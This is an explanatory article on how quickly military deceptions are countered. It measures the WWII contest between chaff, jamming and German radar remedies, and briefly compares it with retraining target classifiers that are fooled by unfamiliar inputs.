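# How fast deceptions are countered: from wartime radar jamming to retrained target classifiers

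## What is a countermeasure cycle, and how can its speed be measured?

In war, each side tries to find the other while staying hidden. Much of the hiding is deception, which means showing the enemy's observers something false or drowning out what is true. Eventually the deceived side works out what is happening and finds a remedy, and the deceiver has to try something else. A countermeasure cycle is one such round, from the deception through the remedy to the deceiver's response. In the Second World War, the observer was very often a person at a radar screen. Today it is often an image classifier, a program trained to assign a label such as "truck" to a picture, or a detector, which also marks where the object is in the picture.

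Admiral Ernest King, who led the US Navy for most of the war, described a "see-saw of techniques" in his final report of December 1945. He wrote that the side that countered a new weapon quickly, before its opponent had perfected it, had a decided advantage. Morse and Kimball (1951) reprint the passage in *Methods of Operations Research*, partly to promote their own field, the scientific study of military operations. Clark, Crone and Patt go further in *The Quick and the Dead*, arguing that a force that adapts faster can decisively defeat one with better weapons. They point to Ukraine, where equipment and tactics change over weeks rather than years. Testing either claim requires a measure of speed, and there is more than one reasonable way to get one.

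### What the radar operator saw

A radar sends out a short, powerful burst of radio waves (a pulse) in a narrow beam, and its receiver picks up the faint echo from any solid object in the beam. Radio waves travel 328 yards in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the delay gives the distance. *Theory of Radar*, a chapter of a wartime US Navy manual, gives the example of an aircraft 32,800 yards away, where the pulse takes 100 microseconds to reach the aircraft and the echo takes another 100 to return. The operator finds the bearing by turning the antenna until the echo is strongest.

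The echoes appeared on a cathode-ray tube, the forerunner of the television screen. On the most common display, the A-scope, a spot of light moved across the tube at a steady speed and drew a bright line. An echo knocked the spot upwards and left a spike, or "pip". If the spot moves an inch every 100 microseconds, the aircraft in the manual's example makes a pip two inches along the line, and the operator can read the range off a scale. Another display, the plan position indicator, drew a map with the antenna at the centre and the echoes as bright spots. On both displays, the operator had to infer an aircraft from a pip or a spot, and the deceptions of the 1940s exploited that inference.

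Chaff, which the British called Window and the Germans Düppel, consists of strips of metal foil or metallised paper, each about half as long as the radar's wavelength. At that length a strip returns a strong echo for its size, and a cloud of thousands fills the screen with echoes. No simple filter removes them, because the echoes are real. *Window Effect* (Sundin, 2018) reproduces a British government photograph of the display of a German Giant Würzburg radar, in which a single target stands out on one half and chaff makes the targets indistinguishable on the other. Chaff hides only what is inside the cloud, and after about ten minutes the cloud is too thin to hide much. To conceal a formation from a radar with a one-microsecond pulse, an aircraft flying at 200 knots had to release a bundle of thousands of strips every second.

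Jamming means transmitting radio energy on the receiver's own frequency. On an A-scope, it turns the clean line into dense "grass" in which no pip stands out. The jammer's advantage grows with distance, because the echo travels both ways and weakens with the fourth power of the range, while the jamming travels one way and weakens only with the square. Doubling the range therefore cuts the echo to a sixteenth and the jamming to a quarter. There is always some range inside which an aircraft's own jammer cannot hide it. The radar crew could also change frequency, since one jammer covered only a narrow band, but an alert enemy would retune within a few minutes.

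### What a classifier does

A classifier learns from examples. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues, describes supervised learning as a process in which people pair each example with the right answer and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal values until its errors on those examples are small. Engineers then normally freeze the values and install the program on a drone, a camera or a missile. In use, the program takes in a new image and outputs a label, usually with a confidence score. The inference that the radar operator made afresh each time is therefore settled before the classifier leaves the laboratory.

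This works only as far as the examples resemble the program's inputs in the field, and West and colleagues say that in defence they rarely do. Engineers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the training examples, so that nobody can rely on the output. Researchers disagree about how unlike it must be. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some count only entirely new classes of object, while others also count familiar objects in an unfamiliar style or setting. The wider sense is the useful one for deception because it includes familiar objects whose appearance has been changed, such as trucks painted in stripes, as some have been in Ukraine.

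A classifier may give no sign that an input is unusual. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) points out that modern models often give wrong answers with high confidence on such inputs. A radar operator, by contrast, could hardly miss that his screen had filled with noise, even if he did not know why. West and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes, because the training images contained no people behaving like that. They say the remedy would be to capture the data from the missed detections and retrain on it. That requires someone to find out first that the system missed them.

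### The deceived side's five steps

It helps to divide the response into five steps, because different people carry them out and each can hold up the rest.

| Step | For a radar crew | For a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | The operator, or staff officers studying losses | People who compare the outputs with what was really there, or monitoring software |
| Diagnose the trick | Intelligence officers and radar engineers | Analysts who collect and label the missed images |
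| Devise a remedy | Laboratories, or experienced operators who find a better way of working the set | Engineers who retrain the program |
| Field it | Technicians who modify the first sets | Testers, the authority that approves the new version, and the technicians who install it on the first machines |
| Spread it through the force | Factories, depots and training schools | Whoever sends the update to all the other machines |

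For a classifier, the last two steps make up redeployment. Clark and colleagues describe a simpler loop with three stages: collect data from contact with the enemy, develop a change, and deploy it. But this loop combines noticing a problem with diagnosing it, and the first can happen long before the second.

From early 1943 Allied aircraft hunted German U-boats with a radar whose wavelength, about 10 centimetres, the U-boats' warning receivers could not pick up. (This was concealment of a radar rather than deception of one, but the contest follows the same pattern.) The U-boat Command soon saw from its losses that something was wrong, but could not find the reason. Morse and Kimball relate that it suspected an infrared detector and tried special paints, then decided that the aircraft were homing on radiation from the German receivers, and banned the receivers. Meanwhile, the German air force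 had captured one of the new radars intact and its scientists had soon worked out the radar's characteristics, but the news took some six months to reach the navy.

Sometimes one person could complete most of the cycle. In February 1942, two German battleships ran the English Channel behind heavy jamming, which caused a small panic among British radar operators. It later emerged that a trained operator could have read through that type of jamming without much difficulty. Such an operator notices the jamming, diagnoses it and applies the remedy in a single watch, but the remedy spreads slowly because every other operator has to learn the skill too.

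Classifiers are less self-contained. The US Navy's Project AMMO builds target-recognition programs for unmanned underwater vehicles, and ExecutiveBiz lists Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory among the developers of the models. Five software firms supply the tools under agreements with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that one of the five, Domino Data Lab, won a further $16.5 million for work that includes retraining and deploying the models. Counting the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, ten organisations have some part in the recognition software for one kind of vehicle.

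Software may be able to take over part of the job of noticing a deception. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 21 methods for flagging out-of-distribution inputs, across 56 models, to see how a model's training affects their performance. This matters because the usual remedy for a deception is further training, and a method that worked on the old version of the model may not work equally well on the new one.

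### Two ways to count useful life

A deception's useful life runs from its first use until it no longer gives its user a worthwhile advantage. The simplest estimate adds up the steps:

useful life = notice + diagnose + devise + field + spread

Suppose the deceived side takes 5 days to notice a deception, 5 to diagnose it, 8 to devise a remedy, 2 to field it and 40 to spread it. The deception's life is then 60 days. The first 5 days are the noticing lag, the time between the deception's first success and the deceived side realising that something is wrong.

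The sum includes only time after first use, so good intelligence can shorten it a great deal. The Allies learned from spies and prisoners that Germany was building a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. By the time it was first used, they had nearly finished the calculations and trials for a decoy noisemaker that a ship could tow. The torpedo sank a few destroyers before they received the gear. According to Morse and Kimball, it hit no destroyer that was towing the noisemaker as instructed. Most of the noticing, diagnosing and devising took place before the torpedo's first use, so that time is not counted.

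The sum has a more basic weakness, which is that it treats the trick as fully alive until the last unit has the remedy. In the example the trick works everywhere for 20 days and then on fewer and fewer units for 40. To allow for this, let E(t) be the share of the original effect that remains on day t, starting at 1, and take the area under the curve:

useful life in full-effect days = ∫ E(t) dt

A full-effect day is one day at full strength, or two at half strength. If the remedy spreads evenly from day 20 to day 60, the area is 20 days plus half of 40, or 40 full-effect days over 60 calendar days. When each unit is fully exposed until it gets the remedy and immune afterwards, the area equals the average time units waited for the remedy, which is also 40 days here.

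Partial remedies make speed harder to measure. If a remedy permanently leaves a quarter of the effect in place, the area keeps growing, so the measurement needs a closing date. Over 100 days, the trick in the example would yield 55 full-effect days, compared with 40 under a complete remedy. The sum of the steps stays finite, but only because somebody has already decided whether a quarter of the effect counts as worthwhile.

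### How much of the time is the deceiver covered?

The deceiver wants some trick to be working as much of the time as possible, which is not quite the same as wanting one trick to last long. If each trick works for L days and he then needs D days to field the next one (his reply lag), he is covered for L/(L+D) of the time.

A deceiver whose tricks last only 12 days, but who can replace each one in 3, is covered by a working trick 80% of the time. Another deceiver, whose tricks last 120 days but take 180 days to replace, is covered only 40% of the time. A deceiver can therefore be covered most of the time even if each trick is short-lived. To reduce the first deceiver's coverage to 40%, the other side would have to counter each trick in 2 days instead of 12.

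The share depends only on the ratio of D to L, so it doesn't change if a new technology makes both sides twice as fast. The formula leaves out the effort required, which differs greatly between the two cases. Over 300 days, the quick deceiver needs twenty tricks and the slow one needs one. D also counts only the time spent on a replacement after the old trick fails, so if the next trick is already ready, D is zero and the share is 100%, however short the lives are. If a trick fades gradually, the numerator should count full-effect days and the denominator calendar days. For example, a trick with 40 full-effect days spread over 60 calendar days, followed by a 20-day reply lag, gives 40/(60 + 20), or 50%.

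### Why the measurements are rough

Nobody observes E(t) directly. It has to come from counting results, and the best wartime model for doing so is probably the chart that Morse and Kimball give for British aircraft hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. Raw sightings would mislead, since they rise whenever more aircraft fly or more U-boats are about. The analysts therefore computed a sweep rate, the area that an aircraft effectively searched in an hour:

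sweep rate = (sightings × area of the Bay) / (hours flown × U-boats present)

The search rate was around 300 square miles an hour in the first half of 1942. It dropped to about a fifth of that when the U-boats got receivers that warned them of the radar then in use. Shorter-wave radar brought the rate back up by the summer of 1943, but it fell again in the autumn. Two cycles are clearly visible in two years, at a resolution of about a month.

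Even this careful measure is affected by factors other than equipment. In another region the sweep rate rose sharply from April to May, and the analysts later found that almost all of the increase occurred because the U-boats had changed tactics, coming closer to shore and staying longer on the surface. In a third region the rate was only a third of that in neighbouring regions because three-quarters of the flying was close to shore, where an hour of flying was a tenth as productive as it was farther out. Bomber losses are also hard to interpret. After the British first used chaff, over Hamburg in July 1943, any change in losses on later raids could reflect the weather, the choice of target or the route as well as a German countermeasure.

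The date a deception was first used is also uncertain. The deceiver keeps it secret if possible, and the victim's records begin only when the victim notices, so the noticing lag is the interval those records are least likely to show. The deceiver doesn't know how well the deception is working either. A jamming crew could judge its success only by how the radar reacted, and American operators learned to leave their sets running even when the screen was unreadable, to avoid revealing that the jamming had worked. Historians can date events more accurately once they can compare both sides' archives, which they cannot do while a war is still in progress.

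The end of a cycle may be even harder to date than its start. Morse and Kimball write in one chapter that U-boats had receivers for the 10-centimetre radar by the autumn of 1943, and in another that the first effective ones came into service in April 1944. Both may be right, since the early sets were crude portable units on a stick and were often out of order, but the choice of date changes the length of the radar's advantage by about six months. The end is also hard to date because the radar lost effectiveness partly through the receivers, which worked some of the time, and partly through aircrews' belief that they always worked. Several Allied squadrons switched their radar off altogether when they heard of the new receivers, although sighting data soon showed that the receivers were far from certain protection.

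## How quickly did German defenders adapt to chaff after July 1943?

On the night of 24/25 July 1943, British bombers dropped chaff over Germany for the first time, on a raid against Hamburg. It hid them from almost every radar the German night defences used to aim guns or guide fighters. A few radar operators could still pick out bombers that same night. The fighter force changed its tactics over the next three or four weeks, and new equipment took about two to six months to reach the units in any number.

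### The defence before Hamburg

General Josef Kammhuber had been building the German night-fighter force since 1940. His system, Himmelbett ("four-poster bed"), divided the approaches to Germany into boxes about 20 miles wide. O'Dell describes the equipment in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*. A long-range radar called Freya gave the first warning of a raid. Würzburg radars, which had a shorter range but were far more accurate, then tracked the bomber and the fighter. A controller watched both positions on a plotting table and talked the pilot to within sight of the bomber. In February 1942 the fighters also began to carry a small radar, Lichtenstein, for the last few miles. Other Würzburgs aimed the anti-aircraft guns (flak) and the master searchlights, whose beams the smaller searchlights followed.

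A box typically held one fighter and dealt with one bomber at a time. In May 1942, a year before they used chaff, the British exploited this limit by sending their bombers to Cologne through a single box in a tight stream. The three successive waves lost 4.8%, 4.1% and 1.9% of their aircraft. O'Dell reads the falling losses as a sign that the stream progressively overwhelmed the defenders.

The two accurate radars also worked on similar wavelengths, 53.5 centimetres for Würzburg and 61 for Lichtenstein. A strip of foil about 27 centimetres long is close to half of either wavelength, so one size of chaff could confuse both. Freya's wavelength of 2.4 metres was much too long for such strips, and the British jammed that radar instead.

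### The night of 24/25 July 1943

Bomber Command, the British night-bombing force, sent 791 aircraft. According to Northlincsweb's *The Introduction of Window*, a history of the raid compiled largely from squadron records, 45 turned back early. The other 746 released about 92 million strips. A crew member in each aircraft pushed out one bundle a minute by hand. The radar on the island of Heligoland showed what looked like 11,000 bombers.

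As the cloud of foil spread towards the city, radar operators noticed that some spots on their screens moved more slowly than others and some seemed to stand still. They could hardly track a real aircraft among them. One operator remembered "an indecipherable jumble of echo points". Fighter crews circled their radio beacons, waiting for directions that never came. Some went looking for the bombers on their own, but their Lichtenstein radar showed the same clutter. Bomber crews saw the searchlights wandering about the sky. The British had left the German voice radio unjammed that night so that they could listen to the controllers, and they heard them panicking.

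Bomber Command lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5% of those it sent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007) puts the usual loss on earlier Hamburg raids at 6%, which would have meant about 47 aircraft. O'Dell prefers a comparison with a July 1942 raid in similar weather that lost 7.2%, which would have meant 57. If nothing else had changed, chaff therefore saved between 35 and 45 bombers and their crews in one night. Some of the lost aircraft had flown outside its cover. The highest-flying bombers were above the falling foil, and 103 Squadron, which was among them, lost three of the four Lancasters that did not return.

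German defenders noticed the chaff within minutes, since nobody could overlook thousands of false echoes. They cannot have taken much longer to work out the cause, because German engineers had already experimented with foil. Göring, the head of the German air force, had seen the results in 1942 and had forbidden further experiments, even on remedies, in case the secret reached Britain. The Germans therefore had no equipment ready to deal with it.

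### What a skilled operator could do

Even on the first night, a few operators found bombers. Northlincsweb mentions men who picked out the steadier echoes from the clutter. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website with unsigned articles, describes operators who spotted a blip moving differently from the rest, and attributes this partly to luck.

Both cues, movement and steadiness, have a physical basis. Foil loses its forward speed almost as soon as it leaves the aircraft and then drifts with the wind, which was light over Hamburg that night, while a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers a mile in 18 seconds. A cloud of foil consists of thousands of tumbling strips, so its echo flickers, while a bomber's stays comparatively constant. An operator who ignored the size of the echoes and watched for steadiness or movement had a chance of picking out a bomber if the foil was sparse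 enough for the bomber's pip to show. The foil was often that sparse at the edges of the cloud and at heights where less of it had spread.

This kind of remedy had a precedent. In December 1942 the British had begun to jam Freya with an airborne transmitter called Mandrel, and to drown out the controllers' voices with engine noise. Weapons and Warfare reports that the operators of the early-warning radars learned "after a short while" to see through Mandrel. British losses, which had dropped from around 5% to a low of 3.3% by February or March 1943, gradually climbed again. It is impossible to say how much of the rise was due to the operators, because the Germans were also moving their radars to other frequencies and raising the power of their radio transmitters.

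Würzburg crews were probably less skilled than crews on a more difficult set might have been. Bauer, in *Deckname Würzburg*, quotes a British report of June 1944 on a captured Würzburg, which found it fairly easy to operate "even with comparatively untrained personnel". The British testers said tracking was smooth provided that the echo stood well above the noise, which chaff prevented. They also noticed that the Würzburg displayed each echo as a solid patch of light, which made searching harder. A crew that had worked well with a clear screen would have needed to learn almost a new job to work through chaff.

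### New tactics

The Germans had begun their quickest force-wide change before Hamburg. Major Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, was annoyed that hundreds of single-seat day fighters stood idle every night. He proposed that experienced pilots fly them over the target and hunt by eye, using the light of searchlights, flares and burning buildings. Kammhuber, who believed in close control from the ground, was not interested. Herrmann went over his head, got permission for a trial, and persuaded the flak commander in Berlin to keep his shells below 5 kilometres so the fighters could operate above them.

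The method became known as Wilde Sau ("Wild Boar"). In Weapons and Warfare's account, Herrmann and eleven other pilots tried it over Cologne on 3 July 1943, without warning the local gunners, and shot down twelve bombers. Göring authorised a full wing the next day. Chaff arrived three weeks later and made no difference to pilots who were not using radar. As with the Allies' towed noisemaker, much of the work on the remedy came before the deception's first use. Unlike the Allies, Herrmann did not know the deception was coming. He was trying to solve the problem of idle fighters and overloaded boxes.

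Bomber crews saw signs of the new tactic within three days. After the second Hamburg raid, on 27/28 July, 103 Squadron recorded that the flak seemed to be mainly unaimed barrage fire and that the searchlights were still erratic. But its crews suspected that the searchlights now provided a bright background so that fighters could see the bombers in silhouette. They also saw German flak shoot down a Messerschmitt 109, a German single-seat fighter.

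According to Weapons and Warfare, German controllers first used a running commentary on the same night. Instead of steering one fighter to one bomber, they broadcast where the bomber stream was and where it was going, and any fighter that could hear them flew towards it. Chaff hid the individual bombers, but it helped the controllers by marking the route of the whole stream as a broad band on their radar screens. One broadcast could serve any number of fighters, so the Germans were no longer limited to one interception per box. That limit had let the bomber stream swamp the old system even before chaff, and the British had now forced the Germans to adopt a system without it.

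Colonel Viktor von Lossberg, another advocate of looser control, proposed using the commentary to feed twin-engined night fighters into the stream long before it reached the target, so that they could fight along its entire route. The tactic was called Zahme Sau ("Tame Boar"). O'Dell dates its first use in strength to 17/18 August, 24 days after chaff first appeared, when the British attacked the rocket-research station at Peenemünde and lost 7% of their force. The tactic accounts for only part of those losses, because the British had chosen a moonlit night in order to see a small target, and the moonlight also helped the fighters.

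The Germans used Wilde Sau only until March 1944. It needed clear weather and plenty of light, and its aircraft had no equipment for flying blind. One pilot explained that if you were above cloud, you looked for a hole to land through and baled out if you could not find one. Accidents and icing increased sharply in the late autumn of 1943. Many of the fighters also flew by day for their regular units, which left little time to maintain them. Zahme Sau lasted because its crews had radar, two engines and more fuel.

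German organisation changed more slowly than tactics in the air. General Schmid, who took over from Kammhuber, moved control of the night battle from individual radar sites to large divisional command posts. In August 1943, much of the information for the running commentary still came by teleprinter, with considerable delays. Radar cover also had a large gap in south-west Germany, where the defenders lost track of whole formations. At a meeting with Göring on 25 September, the air force decided to strengthen the network and replace the teleprinter lines with telephone and radio. The Munich region adopted the new organisation on 6 December, but Göring did not order the services that warned of aircraft and those that tracked them to merge under the fighter commanders until 28 February 1944. The Germans had first tried the running commentary three days after chaff was first used, but they took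 seven months to finish reorganising the system that supplied its information.

### New equipment

German engineers fitted existing Würzburg radars with attachments that helped distinguish aircraft from foil, and equipped fighters with a radar on which foil had little effect.

The Würzlaus attachment exploited the difference in speed between aircraft and chaff. *The Radar War*, by Hepcke, who spent the war examining captured radar equipment for a German research institute, explains the principle. An ordinary Würzburg radar registered only the strength of each echo. Würzlaus added a steady reference signal that made the transmitter start every pulse at the same point in the wave's cycle. The radar could then also register the point in the cycle at which each echo returned, which depends on the exact distance to the target.

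With a wavelength of 54 centimetres, the effect is easy to work out. If a target moves 13.5 centimetres closer, the round trip shortens by 27 centimetres, or half a wavelength, and an echo that had reinforced the reference signal now cancels it. A complete swing there and back takes 27 centimetres of movement:

swings per second = speed towards the radar / 0.27 m

A bomber approaching at 100 metres a second produces about 370 swings a second, and foil drifting at 5 metres a second produces about 19. On the screen, the foil appeared as a gently waving line. The bomber's echo changed height with every pulse, leaving a blurred shape that reminded operators of a washed-out louse (*Laus* in German).

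The same arithmetic shows where the attachment would fail. Only movement towards or away from the radar counts, so a bomber flying across the beam looks much like foil. A strong wind makes the foil look more like a bomber, because at 20 metres a second it produces 74 swings rather than 19. The receiver also adds together all echoes from the same distance and direction, so if there is enough foil, its slow swings hide the bomber's flutter. Hepcke estimates that the British would have needed three times as much chaff to hide as well from a Würzburg with the attachment as from one without it, so a bomber crew could cancel the gain by dropping three bundles instead of one.

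The Nürnberg attachment required more skill from the operator. According to the equipment list on Weapons and Warfare, it allowed a skilled man to distinguish a bomber's return pulse from that of chaff, while Würzlaus required favourable conditions. Nürnberg thus left the chaff echoes in place and gave the operator another way to judge them. An inexperienced operator gained little from it, because he still had to recognise the difference under attack, in the time it took a bomber to cross the gun's field of fire.

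Hepcke writes that the first Würzlaus sets arrived in mid-September 1943, about seven weeks after Hamburg, but the Weapons and Warfare list dates both attachments to November. Hepcke was in a good position to know, though his account is not reliable in every detail (he gives the British losses on the first Hamburg raid as three aircraft). The two dates could both be right if he means the first deliveries and the list gives the date of general use. More advanced versions came too late to matter in this period. One of them, K-Laus, was still being tested in the summer of 1944. It compared each signal with a slightly delayed copy of itself so that anything unchanged cancelled out, and it could be adjusted for the wind.

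These attachments mainly served the guns. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) lists both as modifications to the gun-laying Würzburg. For the fighters, the important new device was the airborne radar Lichtenstein SN-2, which worked on a wavelength of 3.3 metres. A 27-centimetre strip is about a twelfth of that length and reflects very little of the radar's signal. Strips about 1.65 metres long would have worked against SN-2, but the British did not know its wavelength, and they had no chaff for it until September 1944.

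Hepcke puts the change to SN-2 in August 1943, and the Weapons and Warfare list puts it in October. Five weeks is too short to design and manufacture an airborne radar, so if August is right, the work must have begun before Hamburg. O'Dell says most night fighters had the set by early 1944, roughly six months after the first use of chaff. That date is more useful for measuring recovery. The early sets could not show a target at close range, so the fighter also had to carry an old Lichtenstein, and the radar operator worked both at once. The extra aerials slowed the aircraft, and the old set was as easy to confuse as before.

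### What the loss rates show

The table shows the proportion of bombers lost on the raids whose circumstances are clearest, and three monthly averages for raids on Germany. Most of the figures come from O'Dell, and the one for Essen in July 1943 comes from Northlincsweb.

| Date | Target | Lost | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24/25 July 1943 | Hamburg | 1.5% | First use of chaff |
| 25/26 July | Essen | 3.7% | Inland target in the Ruhr |
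| 27/28 July | Hamburg | 2.2% | First running commentary |
| 29/30 July | Hamburg | 3.6% | |
| 2/3 August | Hamburg | 4.1% | Thunderstorm |
| 17/18 August | Peenemünde | 7% | Moonlight; Zahme Sau in strength |
| 23 August to 4 September | Berlin (three raids) | 7.5% | Long flight over Germany |
| November | Monthly average | 4.1% | |
| December | Monthly average | 4.4% | |
| January 1944 | Monthly average | 6.3% | Most fighters have SN-2 by about now |
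| 19/20 February | Leipzig | 9.5% | Long flight over Germany |
| 20/21 February | Stuttgart | 1.5% | Successful diversion |
| 26/27 March | Essen | 1.3% | Successful diversion |
| 30/31 March | Nuremberg | 11.9% | Clear night; diversion failed |

The four Hamburg raids are the best evidence, because they hit the same target with forces of nearly equal size within ten days. If the British would have lost 6% of their bombers without chaff, then chaff cut the loss rate by 4.5 percentage points on the first raid and by 3.8, 2.4 and 1.9 on the next three. The share of the original effect that remained, E(t), therefore fell from 1 to 0.84, 0.53 and 0.42. The last value is too low, because icing, turbulence or lightning brought down at least four of the 30 bombers lost on the fourth raid. Without those losses, E(t) would be about 0.55. Chaff therefore lost about half of its effect within a week,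 and the remaining effect then held steady for a few days.

The numbers behind these percentages are small. The RAF lost 12 aircraft in the first raid, 17 in the second and 28 in the third. The increase of five between the first two raids could easily be chance, but the increase of sixteen between the first and third probably reflects a real recovery by the defenders. It happened too early for new equipment to have caused it. Weapons and Warfare credits Herrmann's single-seat fighters with shooting down more than fifteen bombers over the later Hamburg raids, which would account for a good part of the increase.

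Loss rates from single nights are weak evidence of how fast the Germans adapted, because they also depended on the route. The British lost 3.7% of their bombers at Essen one day after their success at Hamburg, but German adaptation almost certainly does not explain this, since losses were lower again on 27 July. Hamburg is close to the coast, so bombers could reach it with little flying over Germany, whereas a raid on the Ruhr had to cross more of the defences. The route matters even more for Berlin. Of the 1,669 bombers sent there in late August and early September, 125 (7.5%) were lost, which looks like a complete German recovery within six weeks, though some of the losses were surely due to the longer route, which gave fighters more time to find the bomber stream.

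By the winter, loss rates also reflected changes that had nothing to do with whether the Germans could see through chaff. Longer nights let the British attack distant cities, but these flights kept crews within reach of the fighters for hours. On four of the nine winter raids with loss rates below 5%, bad weather had grounded many of the German fighters, so the monthly averages for November and December may understate how far the defence had recovered. Many British crews left their ground-mapping radar (H2S) switched on for the whole flight, and German stations tracked its transmissions, on at least one occasion when the bomber stream was only 40 miles from the British coast. Night fighters also carried receivers that homed on H2S and on the bombers' tail-warning radar.

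Growth in the German night-fighter force explains less of the rise in British loss rates than one might expect. The number of night-fighter crews grew by a little over a fifth in the year from March 1943, from 309 to 376, while the number of Bomber Command crews nearly doubled between January 1943 and March 1944. Because more bombers were flying, the number shot down rose even faster than the loss rate. Loss rates also kept rising after the British withdrew their most vulnerable types from raids on Germany, the Stirling in November 1943 and the older Halifaxes in February 1944.

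O'Dell treats a loss rate above 5% as unacceptable and one above 7% as unsustainable, following wartime RAF studies of how long a bomber force could stand such losses. By that standard, the Germans had clearly recovered by January 1944. On 1 February, Bomber Command suspended operations for two weeks. The Leipzig and Nuremberg raids that followed had higher loss rates than any 1943 raid in the table, and Nuremberg's 11.9% was the command's highest on any major raid of the war. Losses at Stuttgart and Essen in the same weeks were low because Bomber Command sent part of the force elsewhere to mislead the controllers. Hiding individual bombers no longer protected them from the fighters, so the British had by then turned to deceiving the controllers who gave the commentary.

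Chaff did still protect the bombers from the guns. The Germans doubled their heavy flak batteries, yet the number of bombers these shot down barely rose in late 1943, which O'Dell attributes to chaff's continuing effect on the Würzburgs. The gunners had their best night on 24/25 March 1944, at least four months after they got Würzlaus and Nürnberg, because very strong winds scattered both the bombers and their foil. The British lost 72 aircraft that night and attributed 50 of the losses to radar-guided flak.

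## How quickly did the Allies answer the German remedies?

British bombers were jamming the running commentary about a month after German controllers first tried it. The British took nine months or more to interfere with the SN-2 radar, even though they were using suitable chaff for another purpose before they learned its frequency. The American daylight bomber force soon knew when the Germans moved their gun-laying radars to new frequencies, but it had far too few jammers to cover them until the autumn of 1944.

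### The controllers' voices

The British could easily hear the running commentary because the controller broadcast it to every fighter. The Germans first tried the commentary on 27/28 July 1943, and O'Dell dates the first reply, Special Tinsel, to a raid on Mönchengladbach in late August. The bombers already carried Tinsel, an engine-noise jammer they had used since December 1942. For Special Tinsel, a monitoring station in England identified the controller's frequency and told the bombers, so they could all jam it. The reply was quick partly because the aircraft needed no new equipment.

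The British lost 3.8% of their bombers at Mönchengladbach, about half the rate on the three Berlin raids of the same fortnight. The short flight over Germany must explain some of the difference, because Mönchengladbach is close to the Dutch border.

The Germans were also building powerful new transmitters, according to Weapons and Warfare, some of which used very high frequencies (VHF). To jam these, the British used a purpose-built transmitter called Airborne Cigar, which Lancaster bombers of 101 Squadron carried from October 1943. A German speaker on board listened for the controllers and could jam up to three frequencies at once. German crews called the warbling noise "bagpipes". The same autumn, in an operation called Corona, German speakers in England began transmitting false orders that could send night fighter pilots the wrong way.

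The Germans changed method as well as frequency. They sent orders in Morse code and used a forces' radio station, Anne-Marie, as a crude signal, with waltzes sending the fighters to Munich and jazz sending them to Berlin. The British drowned out the Morse with a jammer called Drumstick and the music with another called Dartboard. O'Dell doesn't date these exchanges, but he writes that new jamming often surprised the Germans and disrupted their communications until they found a way round it. Even then, they didn't recover everything they had lost, since music could direct pilots to a city but couldn't give them the bombers' height or latest change of course. Later in the war, some night fighters carried an extra man to help with the radios, and at times the controllers had to guide them with searchlights and star shells.

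The effect on bomber losses is harder to establish. When the British introduced Airborne Cigar on a raid against Stuttgart, they lost 1.2% of the force, against 5% on the previous comparable raid (O'Dell dates the earlier raid to April 1944, which must be a slip). But they also mounted a successful diversion that night. Loss rates then rose through the winter while all this jamming continued. The jamming may have slowed the German recovery, but it did not stop it. Night-fighter crews were also getting equipment that made them less dependent on the controller.

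### The radar that nobody in Britain recognised

The most important German remedy was SN-2, an airborne radar that ordinary chaff hardly affected. The Germans introduced it between August and October 1943, but the British did not discover it until July 1944. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, attributes the delay to the radar's frequency. SN-2 worked at about 90 megahertz (MHz), close to the frequencies of the Freya early-warning radars, so its signals did not stand out.

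SN-2's predecessor, Lichtenstein, had been easier to identify. In 1942 British listeners noticed signals at 490 MHz that they could not match to any known radar. The British sent a Wellington bomber with special receivers on a raid to Frankfurt. Near Mainz the signals grew stronger until a Ju 88 night fighter attacked. The Wellington's crew had to ditch off Dover, but they had shown that the signals came from a night fighter's radar. The British could have looked for SN-2 in the same way, but they first had to notice a suspicious signal. Rising losses were not clear evidence of a new radar, because longer routes and clear nights could also explain them.

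This ignorance led to a large waste of effort. The Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which developed most American jammers, had built a ground transmitter called Tuba to blind the Lichtenstein radar from England at a range of up to 200 miles. It weighed more than 170 tons, filled six lorries and two trailers, and reached England in early 1944. By the time it was ready, the Germans had almost stopped using Lichtenstein. Tuba would have been of limited use even against that radar, because the fighters usually flew too low for it to reach them at more than about 175 miles. It also worked only when a fighter's nose pointed roughly towards England, so it could protect bombers only on the way home. The RAF nevertheless used it during many raids that summer and early autumn. Price searched the surviving German records and found no evidence that anyone had noticed the jamming.

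On 13 July 1944, a Ju 88 G-1 night fighter landed at Woodbridge, an emergency airfield in Suffolk. Its pilot had apparently flown in the opposite direction to the one he intended and thought he was near Berlin. Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge* reproduces the Air Intelligence report on the aircraft, dated 16 July. In three days, inspectors had identified the aircraft's radar as SN-2 and measured its frequency at roughly 90 MHz.

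After that, the British could counter SN-2 simply by dropping chaff about 1.65 metres long. Bomber Command had already dropped long "concertina" chaff on the night of the Normandy landings, five weeks before the Ju 88 arrived, to make German coastal radars show two fleets that did not exist. O'Dell writes that the British realised this chaff would also work against SN-2 and were using it within days. If they started using it only in September, the response took about seven weeks. Either delay is short compared with the nine to eleven months the Germans had already been using the radar.

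Ignorance of the SN-2 frequency may not explain the whole delay. The long chaff was new in June 1944, so even if the British had learned the frequency in January, they would still have needed time to make it. That probably would not have taken long, because chaff was already mass-produced. An American machine cut 8,000 short strips a minute, and the Americans had begun flying these machines to England. Countering SN-2 required longer strips, but no new principle or jammer.

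Electronic jamming of SN-2 took longer. In October 1944, three months after the landing, the RAF's specialist countermeasures force, 100 Group, equipped its Fortress aircraft with a jammer called Piperack. The group's Mosquito fighters also received a modified version of Serrate, a receiver that had let British fighters home on Lichtenstein until the Germans changed radars. Another device, Perfectos, sent out a signal that made a German fighter's identification set reply, revealing the fighter's position. The Germans responded by switching the sets off, but then their controllers could no longer tell which aircraft in the bomber stream were German.

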